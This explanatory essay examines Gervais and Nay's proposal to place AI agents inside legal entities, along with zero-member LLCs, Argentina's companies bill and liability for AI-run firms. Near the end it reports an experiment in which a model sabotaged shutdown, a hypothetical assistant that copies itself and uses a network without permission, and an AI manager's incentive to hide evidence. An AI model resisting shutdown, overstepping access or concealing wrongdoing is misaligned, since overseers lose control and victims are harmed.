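# Daniel Gervais and John Nay on "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law"

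## What did Gervais and Nay argue?

Interspecific law is a legal system whose active participants include nonhuman agents as well as humans. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed it in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a three-page Policy Forum article published in *Science* on 27 October 2023. The nonhumans they have in mind are AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human direction. Gervais and Nay think such agents may soon act within the legal system with no human directing them. They would rather place the agents inside legal entities, such as companies, and train them to follow the law than try to stop people from building them.

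Gervais and Nay also wrote a companion article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reprinted it on 1 November 2023 as *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*. In it, they spell out steps that the *Science* abstract compresses into a few lines.

Nay works in business as well as scholarship. His Stanford Law School biography page, *John Nay*, lists him as a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and as founder and chief executive of a company called Norm AI. Vanderbilt Law School's *Converting Regulations into AI Agents* describes a lecture in which Nay spoke about "regulatory" AI agents that monitor the agents a business uses. Gervais and Nay recommend research on much the same thing, which they call AI compliance agents, so Nay has a commercial interest in part of what they propose. The disclosure line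 from The Conversation, which Jotup's *Series LLC* (2023) reproduces, names Nay as head of another firm, Nomos AI, and lists no outside interest for Gervais.

### Persons, natural and artificial

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, and so can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Gervais and Nay start from the usual division between natural persons, who are human beings, and artificial persons, which the law creates. Artificial persons include corporations, nonprofit organisations and limited liability companies (LLCs), a flexible American business form whose owners are normally not personally liable for its debts. A legal person need not have a mind, and a legislature can confer the status on almost anything. In *From Slaves to Synths*, the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole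 ecosystem of Ecuador as examples.

None of these can represent itself, so the river has human guardians and the corporation has directors. Gervais had already argued in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* (2021) that nonhuman subjects of law exercise whatever rights they have through human proxies, because legal rules can act only on human minds.

Gervais and Nay also count animals among the nonhumans that people have occasionally admitted as legal subjects, though including them is generous. Chesterman recounts that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, sought writs of habeas corpus, which free someone from unlawful detention, for two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. The judges acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused, reasoning that rights presuppose duties. Critics replied that infants and people in comas bear no duties either.

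Chesterman distinguishes two kinds of reasons for making something a legal person. Instrumental reasons concern convenience, such as simplifying trade or fixing responsibility, while inherent reasons concern moral worth. Corporations are legal persons mostly for convenience, whereas the chimpanzees' lawyers argued that their clients were autonomous and self-aware. Much confusion about AI and legal personhood comes from mistaking instrumental arguments for inherent ones.

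### From language to the law-following company

Gervais and Nay argue that only humans have taken part in law because legal norms and institutions are made of words, which until recently only humans could use. Language models can now use them to some degree, and Gervais and Nay cite AI's proficiency in tax advice, lobbying, contract drafting and legal reasoning. They conclude that the main barrier to nonhuman participation is gone.

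The premise is open to dispute. CHRGJ (2025), a human rights centre at New York University, describes work by César Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues on the communication of sperm whales, in which researchers have found something like a phonetic alphabet. Proof that whales have language would contradict theories that only humans have it. But the argument can still hold, because it depends only on the fact that statutes, contracts and judgments are in human language, so whales with a language of their own would still need humans to file lawsuits for them.

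A more serious difficulty is that language has never been the test for being a person. A newborn baby has no language but is still a natural person, as Gervais (2023) accepts in *Not Quite Like Us*. The river needs a guardian because it has no language, but that does not explain why anyone gave it legal status. So the arrival of language models shows at most that an AI could play an active part in law, and the case for letting it do so has to rest on something else.

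Gervais and Nay find that case in commerce. Companies have handed parts of their financial operations, human resources and network management to AI, and they expect economic interests to speed this up. Several US states do not require humans to oversee an LLC, and some allow an LLC to go on existing with no owner, which might leave an AI in charge of one. In the *Science* abstract, Gervais and Nay call this prospect a "legal singularity", to distinguish it from the better-known singularity at which AI would escape human control, which they treat as conjecture. Their argument requires only an AI agent competent enough to run a business and a statute that does not forbid it.

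If that is coming, they reason, society should prepare the legal form in advance. A company can be sued, and training the AI on legal materials, with AI compliance agents as a further check, is supposed to make lawsuits rarer. Gervais and Nay also prefer existing law to a separate code for machines. Legislators may add rules for artificial agents, but AI should be subject to at least all the laws that bind a human. Much human law, such as marriage law, has no obvious application to software, so this makes most sense as a claim about conduct. They also see a drawback to waiting. In a passage quoted in Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon, the Time for Interspecific Lawmaking is Now*, they warn that without legal wrapping "we lose considerable benefits" in tracking what AI agents do and preventing harm.

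### The case against a ban

Gervais and Nay consider the alternative of ending AI development, but they think "this hard stop will likely not happen," as Vanderbilt Law School quotes the article. They argue that too much innovation and money are at stake, and that the stability of societies has historically relied on continued growth.

This is a judgement about politics, and it leaves open whether a ban would be good if one were achievable. Chesterman shares some of the pessimism, arguing that prohibition seldom stops a technology from spreading, that it may drive the work underground or offshore, and that legislators would struggle to define in computational terms what they were banning. But he points out that red lines exist for human cloning and for biological and chemical weapons, and that about 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence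 until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The forecast may well be right, but it is not enough on its own to support the argument.

It also applies only to the broadest kind of ban. A legislature could require every LLC to have a human in charge without stopping anyone from building AI, and money and momentum are much weaker obstacles to a rule that narrow. Gervais and Nay answer that one permissive state would be enough, since American courts look to the law of the state of formation for a company's internal affairs. That is a reason to want a national rule, or to want other states to refuse to recognize such LLCs, but it hardly shows that the rule is impossible. Gervais himself had recommended narrower prohibitions in the 2021 article, where one of his five principles would forbid or severely limit the use or autonomy of AI wherever the risks clearly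 outweigh the benefits.

### "Legally inferior" or law-following

Having set aside a ban, Gervais and Nay present two options. In the words that Vanderbilt Law School quotes, people can try to regulate AI "by treating the machines as legally inferior", or they can design AI systems to follow the law and "bring them into the fold now". The phrasing slightly favors the second option, because "legally inferior" sounds like a bad way to treat something, though nobody objects to a hammer having that status. The first option is roughly the present position, in which an AI system is property and the people or companies behind it answer for what it does.

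The problem is that the favoured option contains two proposals, one about how engineers should build AI agents and another about the legal form around them, and either could be adopted without the other. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that AI agents that take consequential actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal classification. A bank could use an agent trained to refuse illegal instructions, own it outright as software, and remain liable for everything it did. That agent would be both law-following and "legally inferior". Somebody could also put an agent with no legal training in charge of an LLC.

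Gervais and Nay argue that an AI with the job of running a company and keeping it insured would have an incentive to learn the applicable law and obey it. If they are right, giving an AI a legal form helps make its conduct lawful. But this is a claim about how AI systems respond to incentives, and it needs its own evidence.

Nor do the two options exhaust the field. Chesterman sets out four others:

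- States could declare by statute that only humans and their collective institutions may be legal persons.
- They could criminalise the creation of self-aware or self-replicating machines.
- They could grant AI systems a limited "agency status" in areas such as trading or logistics, so that a system acts on behalf of humans and never in its own name, with liability always traceable to someone.
- They could agree on an international charter to keep any one country from granting or denying recognition on its own in a way that unsettles the rest.

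The third is the closest to a real alternative to Gervais and Nay's plan, because it lets AI do much of the same commercial work without creating a new kind of legal subject. Chesterman's general position is that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He would still accept corporate structures for AI systems "if needed", provided that any limit on liability was transparent and subject to the ordinary rules. On the practical question, his view is closer to Gervais and Nay's than their conclusions suggest.

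### Three claims that commentators ran together

If an AI ran a corporation, the legal rights would still belong to the corporation, as they do under a human chief executive. The executive does not come to own the company's buildings by managing them, and the company's contracts stay in force if the board replaces the executive. *AI As Legal Entities* (2023), a blog post that summarised the idea on the day the article appeared, was therefore wrong to conclude that an AI running an entire corporation "would then have the legal rights of an artificial person".

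The claim that an AI may itself become a subject of law is separate from the claim that a company run by an AI has legal status, and both are separate from the claim that AI deserves rights. Robert Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards*, explains the difference between the first two. If the law made an AI a person in its own right, the AI could serve as a director, partner or manager, much as a human or a company can today. Otherwise the AI is the firm's property, however many decisions it makes.

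Gervais and Nay make both of those claims and do not always distinguish them, so some of the blogger's confusion was already in their writing. The *Science* abstract describes nonhuman entities entering the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject. The article's standfirst, preserved in a library record, is more cautious and refers to "nonhuman AI-led corporate entities" that law could recognise. In the Conversation article, they identify the new type of artificial person about to enter the scene as "artificial intelligence systems", but the only mechanism they describe there is an LLC run by an AI.

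Gervais and Nay's reasons are all practical: to reduce undesired behaviour, to give legal action a target and to guide research. They do not argue that AI deserves rights, and neither the abstract nor the Conversation article bases its argument on whether an AI can suffer or has interests of its own. Others have since given different practical reasons for a similar idea. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has compared legal status for AI entities to the invention of the limited liability corporation. The attraction in that case is new economic activity, whereas Gervais and Nay mainly wanted control.

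### Where the "species" came from

The biological vocabulary comes from Gervais, who used it before the collaboration. In the 2021 article he described AI machines as a new "species" of intelligent agents that can perform cognitive tasks only humans could perform until recently, and can act on the world without human proxies. He titled a closing section "An interspecific justice horizon". He used the adjective again in the April 2023 essay and explained in a note that "specific" there is the adjectival form of "species".

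Gervais's conclusions in 2021 were quite different from those in *Science*. He wrote that human law can imprison a person but cannot force a crow to fly west instead of east, and that it has no more direct control over a machine than over the crow. A court order addressed to an AI would work only through the humans responsible for the machine. He therefore argued that regulation should bind programmers, users and owners, and require them to build in kill switches and ethical rules. He considered legal personhood for machines and rejected it, citing among the existing proposals a 2014 paper by the law professor Shawn Bayern on the ownerless LLC. He argued that the law's ability to make a machine a person is no reason to do so. He saw "little sense" in inviting machines "to our table" until they actually understand human rules and can be made to obey them directly.

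The April 2023 essay is mainly about whether an intelligent machine could ever be a natural person. Under Gervais's test, a court should treat an entity as human if it is a biological embodiment with the ability to be rational and moral. Someone with a brain implant who can recite 500,000 digits of π passes this test, but a person's mind moved into an artificial vessel does not. The essay is more open to artificial personhood than the 2021 article. Gervais writes that granting AI machines legal personality "might ultimately be a good practical way forward", though it should not happen until their degree of moral agency is sufficient.

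Six months later he and Nay were urging people to bring AI into the legal system "now". The texts show a change in what Gervais recommends, although neither the *Science* abstract nor the Conversation article mentions his earlier position. Part of the change seems to be that one of his earlier conditions was being met. In 2021 he wanted machines that understood human rules, and by October 2023 he and Nay thought that language models had begun to understand them. His earlier demand for sufficient moral agency is absent from the October texts, in which he and Nay ask only for compliance.

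In April, Gervais had refused to treat corporations as a precedent for AI personhood, partly because humans generally control them. An LLC with no human owner or manager lacks that control. This weakens a possible defense of the later proposal, that his earlier objections concerned machines as persons, whereas the proposal leaves that role to a company.

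## Can an AI already run a company with no human owner?

Gervais and Nay's forecast depends on American company law allowing an LLC to continue with no owner while software makes its decisions. Shawn Bayern, a professor at Florida State University, makes the detailed case for this. Gervais had earlier cited Bayern's 2014 paper but declined to follow it. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) restates the method for creating such an LLC and defends it against critics.

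Bayern is concerned only with the basic capacities of a legal person, not constitutional rights. The software need not be intelligent, and an automated broker of cloud storage would qualify. In his scheme, the LLC is the legal person, and the software gets the practical benefit of that status by controlling the LLC.

### Bayern's four steps

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
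2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the contract that sets the rules for running it. Under this agreement, the LLC will act as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any hardware that the system needs and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws. What remains is a zero-member LLC, a company that continues to exist with no owner.

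Forming a one-person LLC is routine, although Bayern notes that lawyers once saw one-person companies as a loophole. No one doubts that an LLC can own software. Transferring the AI to the company, though, may be harder today than it looked in 2019. A founder can transfer a model with downloadable weights, but the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, and a company that rents one could lose its manager if the developer closes the account.

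One objection to the operating agreement, which Bayern traces to the work of his colleague Lauren Scholz, is that a contract to do whatever a program decides may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the drafter can make this one as definite as necessary. Someone must still be able to prove the system's output in court. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, a post on an Oxford law faculty blog, compares the agreement to an everyday arrangement in which businesses pay their owners by formulas that software calculates, and the result is binding even if no human understands the details.

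The company must also be able to answer a lawsuit, since a defendant who fails to respond can lose by default. Bayern suggests the founder could retain a lawyer from the start, with power only to defend the company.

Most of the dispute concerns the founder's exit.

### The time limits in the statutes

More than twenty American states base their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law from the Uniform Law Commission. Under the act, the events that dissolve a company include "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Taken alone, those words would dissolve Bayern's company about three months after the founder left.

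Bayern reads the 90-day rule as a default, which applies only if the operating agreement doesn't replace or remove it. The act lists the rules that no agreement may change, and that list includes some grounds for dissolution but not the 90-day rule. The official comment to the 2013 version supports his reading, since it describes the whole section on dissolution as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or a state agency. On this reading, a founder could replace 90 days with 90 years or remove the limit altogether. The textual argument is good, though a founder would still have to check the version that a particular state enacted.

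New York's statute is less helpful to him. An LLC there dissolves if "at any time there are no members", but an exception refers to 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", counted from when the last member's membership ends. Bayern reads this as express permission for an LLC to exist without members for as long as its agreement provides.

A stricter reader could answer that the exception exists to give the company time to find a new owner. Bayern's own footnote supports this, since he describes the limits in New York and the uniform act as time limits for appointing a new member. If that is their purpose, a founder who set the period at a thousand years, with no plan to admit a new member, would be using the exception to abolish the rule. New York's wording also refers to some other "period", which is hard to read as no limit at all.

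Virginia may be the best state for Bayern's purposes. Its statute allows an LLC to start without members, and by his account it sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. The uniform act also allows people to create an LLC before it has members, which lawyers do to have a "shelf" company ready when a client needs one. Bayern concedes that a shelf company is different from one that software runs indefinitely. These provisions show that an LLC can exist without members, but letting a company wait for its first owner is weak evidence that legislators meant to let one go without owners permanently.

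Even if the stricter reading prevails, the company still exists on the 91st day. Dissolution begins a period of winding up, in which somebody collects what the company is owed, sells its assets and pays its creditors. The company can still sue and defend itself in court. Bayern points out that winding up may take years and that non-members can carry it out, perhaps with an algorithm in control. But winding up is meant to close the business, so it offers little to a founder who wants the business to grow.

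### Would a court allow it?

Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer, who attacked the technique in a series of blog posts and then in a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. He relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC.

Bayern replies that the same sentence includes the qualification "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the dissolution section is such a context because it provides for a period without members. He adds that the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

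Scherer also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to manage an LLC. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC falls into one category or the other, whether or not it has members. Scherer further argues that New York's managers must be human because the statute refers to a manager as "him or her". Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies for decades, in New York and elsewhere. Bayern has the stronger argument on both points.

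Scherer's broader objection is harder to dismiss. Courts sometimes reject a literal reading of a statute because the result would be absurd, and Scherer thinks they would do so here. Bayern responds with an example in which a robot has its LLC buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. If they sue, the court could hardly return the house to the seller, who has already been paid, and it is not obvious that the neighbours have suffered any legal wrong. Bayern thinks judges would look for an actual harm before undoing a finished transaction.

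The story shows that neighbours would have a poor case, but other parties are more likely to challenge the company. A state agency might seek to dissolve it, as Bayern acknowledges. A lender or a buyer who regretted a deal might argue that the company had already dissolved and should not be making new contracts. Those parties would have a reason to bring a challenge early and a clearer right to do so than the neighbours.

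Bayern also cites a Vermont law that lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology" (a shared digital ledger). He takes it as a sign that policy is moving towards software control. The law suggests that legislators are comfortable with software making a company's decisions, but it doesn't show that a company can do without members.

In 2019, Bayern cited no court ruling on an AI-run LLC. He reports that one of Scherer's objections was that no one had ever put an algorithm in control of an LLC with no members. Both men were therefore predicting how judges would rule. Unless a court has since settled the question, anyone who follows the four steps could end up in the first case to decide it.

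Bayern limits his claim to what the statutes allow. He leaves aside both the question of whether legislators should change them and the warning by Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, about the dangers of such companies.

### Owners with no power

Bayern also argues that a founder could avoid the need for a zero-member LLC by setting up two LLCs, making each a member of the other and then leaving both. Each company would have a member, so the 90-day period would never begin, and no human would own either of them. Delaware's corporation statute stops a corporation from voting its own shares through another corporation that it controls, but Bayern finds no similar bar in the typical LLC statute.

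Human members could also stay on as figureheads. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen more or less at random, who each accept a small payment to join. Any new business decision needs 990 votes, and 20 members have promised in advance to vote no, so the members can never overrule the software. A simpler version needs only four people who support the project. They agree that any interference requires a unanimous vote and promise one another not to interfere.

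In the blog post, Bayern goes further and suggests that a single cooperative human would be enough, because that person's formal power to change the agreement makes little practical difference. In the essay, Bayern more cautiously calls an arrangement with one remaining founder "fragile", since a sole member can by default rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits. The founder can reduce this risk by requiring an outsider's approval for any amendment, which the uniform act allows. Members can also ask a court to dissolve a hopelessly deadlocked company, though judges rarely agree. A human who is meant to be only a figurehead may therefore still have a little power over the company.

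This argument supports Gervais and Nay's case better than the zero-member LLC does. An LLC with one human member is plainly lawful, and its operating agreement can delegate many decisions to software. An AI agent good enough to run a business could therefore run an American company now, with a human owner who does nothing. So a legislature would achieve little by requiring every LLC to have a human member. It would have to require someone who has real control or who answers for what the company does.

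Bayern's last practical argument is weaker. Operating agreements are private, and he observes that an organiser could hide the arrangement or falsely name a member. That may well be true, but it shows only that the rule would be hard to enforce. Gervais and Nay claim that the law already leaves room for such companies, and the possibility of fraud doesn't support that claim.

### How far one state's rule would reach

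Bayern needs only one state to accept his reading. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal organisation, wherever in the United States it does business. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule to corporations in a 2005 case, and the uniform act has a similar provision for LLCs. If Virginia allowed an LLC to continue indefinitely without members, a court in another state would ordinarily apply Virginia law to decide whether the company needed any. Founders could then choose to form their LLCs in Virginia, as many corporations already choose Delaware.

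The doctrine covers matters inside the company, such as who its members are, how they vote and who may manage it. The company is still subject to other states' laws when it sells goods, hires workers or injures someone. Bayern accepts that a zero-member LLC would still face lawsuits, outside regulation and possible dissolution by the state. A state that wanted to keep out AI-run lenders could require a responsible human for a lending licence without changing the company's internal rules. A company without one would still exist but could not lend there.

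Lawmakers can also change the doctrine, and Bayern claims only that other states would recognise these companies "under current law". The doctrine is American, so it gives such a company no right to recognition abroad.

### Argentina's companies bill

American legislators wrote their LLC statutes for human businesses, but Bayern found that the statutes could also accommodate software. Argentina's government has tried to authorise AI-run companies explicitly. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to overhaul its 1972 general companies law. The bill would give owners much more freedom to set their own rules, as the American LLC does, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

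The bill has two provisions for automation. One would let companies do business through algorithms or AI agents without employees if they put "Automated" in their names. The other would create a new type of company based on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which code on a blockchain carries out some or all of the group's decisions.

Press accounts disagree about how much human responsibility the original bill required. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that it did not require a responsible human. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) said it required a human legal representative, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation and, where money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer.

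Separating the two provisions resolves much of the conflict. The Next Web's list concerns the DAO company, and the bill's text supports it. Article 260 requires human administrators, whose appointment and departure must go on the public register. Article 261 requires the founding document to identify the promoter, the person setting the company up. The promoter's unlimited liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered. After that, the company's assets cover its debts and any damage its code causes, while administrators are liable for their own deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers or breaches of the law. So iProfesional was wrong to present the DAO company as one that could have operated with no human involvement.

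The position of the "Automated" companies is less clear. According to iProfesional, the bill let them use AI for operations and administrative decisions without specifying that a human had to be responsible. The Next Web cites legal commentary that directors would still be liable for the conduct of any AI system they set up or oversaw. Both could be right, because ordinary directors' liability can apply even if the bill doesn't require companies to name a responsible person. But that liability is of little use if there is no human director. A company without employees can still have directors and owners, and it is unclear from the two accounts whether an automated company had to have either. The Next Web did report, however, that human shareholders would be optional in what the government called a "non-human corporation".

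Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He said he saw no reason to expect such companies to be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Senators and others had doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The plan also led to a public exchange between President Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The bill then stalled until the governing bloc revived the committee debate in August.

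On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads that bloc in the Senate, announced a retreat under which automated companies would need a natural or legal person to take responsibility for them. Bullrich said the aim was "concrete, physical, human" control, so that responsibility would not disappear if one of them caused a disaster.

Bullrich's details do not quite match that aim. As iProfesional quotes the proposal, the company's administrative body would include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. Unless the final wording requires a human at some level, one automated company might be able to supervise another, which would be close to Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other. Bullrich had not yet published that wording, and iProfesional expected no vote by the full Senate before the second week of September.

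Ten days after the announcement, Beraza (2026) reported in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that the bloc was still negotiating changes to win enough votes. On 30 November the government called extraordinary sessions of Congress to consider 11 bills, according to El Ágora Digital's *Milei convocó a extraordinarias con el apuro de suspender las PASO* (2026). As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the companies bill is among them or whether the Senate had already voted on it.

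## Would legal status make AI-run companies accountable?

Gervais and Nay's practical case for legal status is that it lets an injured person sue the company itself. A company has a name, an address for legal papers and its own property. A court can order it to pay damages, or issue an injunction ordering it to do something or to stop. They also rely on insurance. An insurer can raise its price or refuse to renew after a run of claims, so a company that needs cover has a reason to obey the law.

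The injunction is the less certain remedy. Directors who ignore a court order risk fines or jail, but a court can't jail software. If no human is in charge, the court would have to direct its order at outsiders the company depends on, such as its bank or server host. That could shut the company down quickly, but it would be much less useful for making the company redesign a faulty product.

### What a victim could collect

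Suppose an AI agent runs an LLC that delivers medical supplies by drone. The company has $50,000 in assets and $1 million of liability insurance. One of the agent's decisions causes $3 million of harm, and a court awards the victims the full amount. The insurer pays $1 million and the company pays its $50,000, leaving $1.95 million unpaid.

The shortfall would be the same if a human ran the company, since it comes from the LLC's limited liability. But the victims could also sue a human manager, who is personally liable for harm caused by their own carelessness. An AI manager has no house or savings to take. Few human managers could pay $1.95 million either, but they know they could lose everything they have.

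Lawmakers could reduce the shortfall by making the founder liable without limit, or by requiring a minimum level of insurance. Ignoring legal costs, the sums come out like this:

| Arrangement | Victims receive | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 in assets, $1 million of insurance | $1.05 million | $1.95 million |
| The same, plus a liable founder with $600,000 | $1.65 million | $1.35 million |
| The same, plus a liable founder with at least $1.95 million | $3 million | nothing |
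| Minimum insurance of $2 million | $2.05 million | $950,000 |
| Minimum insurance of $3 million | $3 million | nothing |

The shortfall also affects how the company behaves before an accident. Suppose the agent can save $10,000 by skipping a safety check, and skipping it adds a 1% chance of the $3 million accident. The expected harm is $30,000, so the check is worth doing. But the company's expected loss is only 1% of $50,000, or $500. Unless the insurer notices and charges more, skipping the check gives the company an expected gain of $9,500, and an agent that is good at weighing legal costs will calculate this. With $3 million of cover from an insurer that prices the risk correctly, the premium would rise by about $30,000, more than the company would save by skipping the check.

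Neither remedy is complete. A founder with unlimited liability has a strong reason to supervise the agent, but may be poor, abroad or dead by the time of the accident. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy might not cover an agent that knowingly broke the law. Even so, compulsory insurance does more for the victims here than legal status does, and it can be required without granting that status. Drivers, for example, have to insure their cars even though cars are not legal persons.

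Chesterman takes a similar position. If a self-driving car were a legal person, he argues, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. He would rather require financial security against harm, traceable code, and strict duties of oversight.

### Is existing liability enough?

In the blog post *AI As Legal Entities*, Steven Novella responds to Gervais and Nay by comparing AI to a hammer. Someone who kills with a hammer is responsible for the death, but if the hammer shatters in normal use and injures its owner, the manufacturer is probably liable. By the same reasoning, a driver is responsible for an ordinary car and a manufacturer for one that drives itself. Novella thinks this framework "will get us pretty far".

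Novella agrees with Gervais and Nay that legislators need to write explicit rules. He imagines that a board appoints an AI as chief executive and the AI decides to replace all the female employees with men. He asks whether the AI, the board or the company should answer for that.

The hammer comparison is close to the present law. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI is legally an object everywhere the law has ruled on the question. Courts attribute the harm that objects cause to a person, for example through product liability for manufactured goods or strict liability for animals. Commerce does not require a new kind of legal person either. As Chesterman points out, American law already recognises contracts made by software and treats the software's mistakes as its user's.

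All of this depends on finding a person or company behind the AI that can pay. In an LLC with no owner, the "user" of the AI is the company the AI runs, so under Novella's rule the victims could still collect only from the same $1.05 million. They could also sue the developer for a defective product, or the founder for setting the company up carelessly, but they would have to prove the defect or the carelessness.

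Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give another reason for doubting that human liability is enough. Even careful owners cannot predict or watch every decision their agents make, and trying to would defeat the purpose of having agents. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Walmart, the employee, who alone could easily have prevented the killings, would have had no legal reason to do so. The comparison shows the limits of an employer's control quite well, but it supports sanctioning AI agents only if they respond to sanctions somewhat as employees do.

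### Hidden companies and copied companies

Five years before Gervais and Nay's paper, Lynn LoPucki considered where Bayern's technique might lead. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that companies with no human controllers would prosper "first and most" in crime and terrorism. The police cannot physically catch software, which can copy itself and has no fear of losing a copy. These traits are far more useful to a criminal business than to an honest one. LoPucki's example is a broker of assassinations that matches killers with customers from behind an anonymous LLC and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

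LoPucki argues that a company disguises criminal software by giving it an identity under which it can trade, build up wealth and deal with people who don't know that an algorithm is in control. Refusing the software a certificate of formation could therefore matter even if the software can operate without one.

A better reply is to make companies disclose who owns and controls them. LoPucki doubts that this would work, because most American states sell anonymous companies and compete for the fees, and a company that dislikes its regulator can move to another state or country. In response to LoPucki, Arbel and colleagues argue that lawmakers can set conditions on things an AI-run company cannot do without, such as access to the American market or to computing power.

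That fairly answers the problem of companies moving away, but secrecy remains a problem. Arbel and colleagues themselves note that a Delaware LLC's founding certificate need not name its owners, and that, as of January 2026, federal rules on reporting a company's real owners exempted companies formed in the United States. So the disclosure that would best answer LoPucki was largely missing in the country whose company law Gervais and Nay rely on.

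The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson objects on broader grounds. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she argues that no artefact can be the peer of a human, so making one a legal person would damage both justice and democracy. This argument does not apply to Gervais and Nay, who never claim that an AI is anyone's peer. Her other argument, which does apply to them, is that anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital".

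The drone company shows how that could happen. An owner could divide one risky business among a thousand AI-run LLCs with $50,000 each, and anyone harmed by one of them could collect only from that company's assets and insurance. Human owners have done this on a smaller scale. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the owner of a taxi fleet had split it among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that dividing the business this way was not enough by itself to make him personally liable.

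The best reply to Bryson is that this is an abuse of limited liability that the law can address. Courts can disregard the separate legal status of a company used for fraud or injustice, and legislators could pool the assets of companies with a common owner. However, AI makes the abuse cheaper because each company no longer needs its own human manager. Both remedies also depend on finding an owner, so Bryson's objection is strongest against a company that has none.

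### Can punishment deter an AI manager?

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* ran opinion articles on the same question. President Milei promoted Argentina's plan in "Argentina invites AI to break free", and Harari answered on 8 June with "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). Harari called legal personhood "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems.

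Harari objects that AI-run companies could own assets, hire people and go to court with no human involved or responsible. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) quotes him arguing that human chief executives worry about their company going bankrupt but worry more about spending ten years in prison. An AI chief executive would care only about the company, and prison would mean nothing to it. Bankruptcy would amount to its disappearance, so Harari presumes it would do anything to avoid going bankrupt.

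Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, 2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than human-run ones, people have even more need to identify the assets behind them. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all. He also accused Harari of inconsistency, arguing that if bankruptcy is death to an AI, the AI has more at stake than an executive who faces prison and should be more careful to obey the law.

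This is less of a contradiction than Milei suggests. Fear of bankruptcy encourages a company to obey the law as long as obeying keeps it solvent. After the $3 million accident, the drone company will fail if anyone finds out, so the same fear gives it a reason to hide the evidence. Human executives in that position sometimes hide evidence too, but they risk prison, a threat that still works when the money has run out. Milei promises that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong, but they could only be fined or dissolved, not imprisoned.

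His point about assets is sounder, since a claim on $1.05 million is better than a claim on nothing. But under the ordinary rules that Novella describes, victims can usually sue whoever made or used the AI, and a separate company could leave them worse off if it shields those people.

Both men also assume that a company's bankruptcy would be the end of the AI that runs it, but the same model could be running a hundred other companies. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. A shutdown test differs from a bankruptcy, but the result gives some reason to think that an AI's response to losing one company would depend on whether it expects other copies of itself to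 survive.

### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues build their own proposal around this uncertainty. They describe a household that lets an AI assistant improve its internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who controlled the agent that approved the connection. A court would have to know which AI did what, and for whom, before it could decide who should pay.

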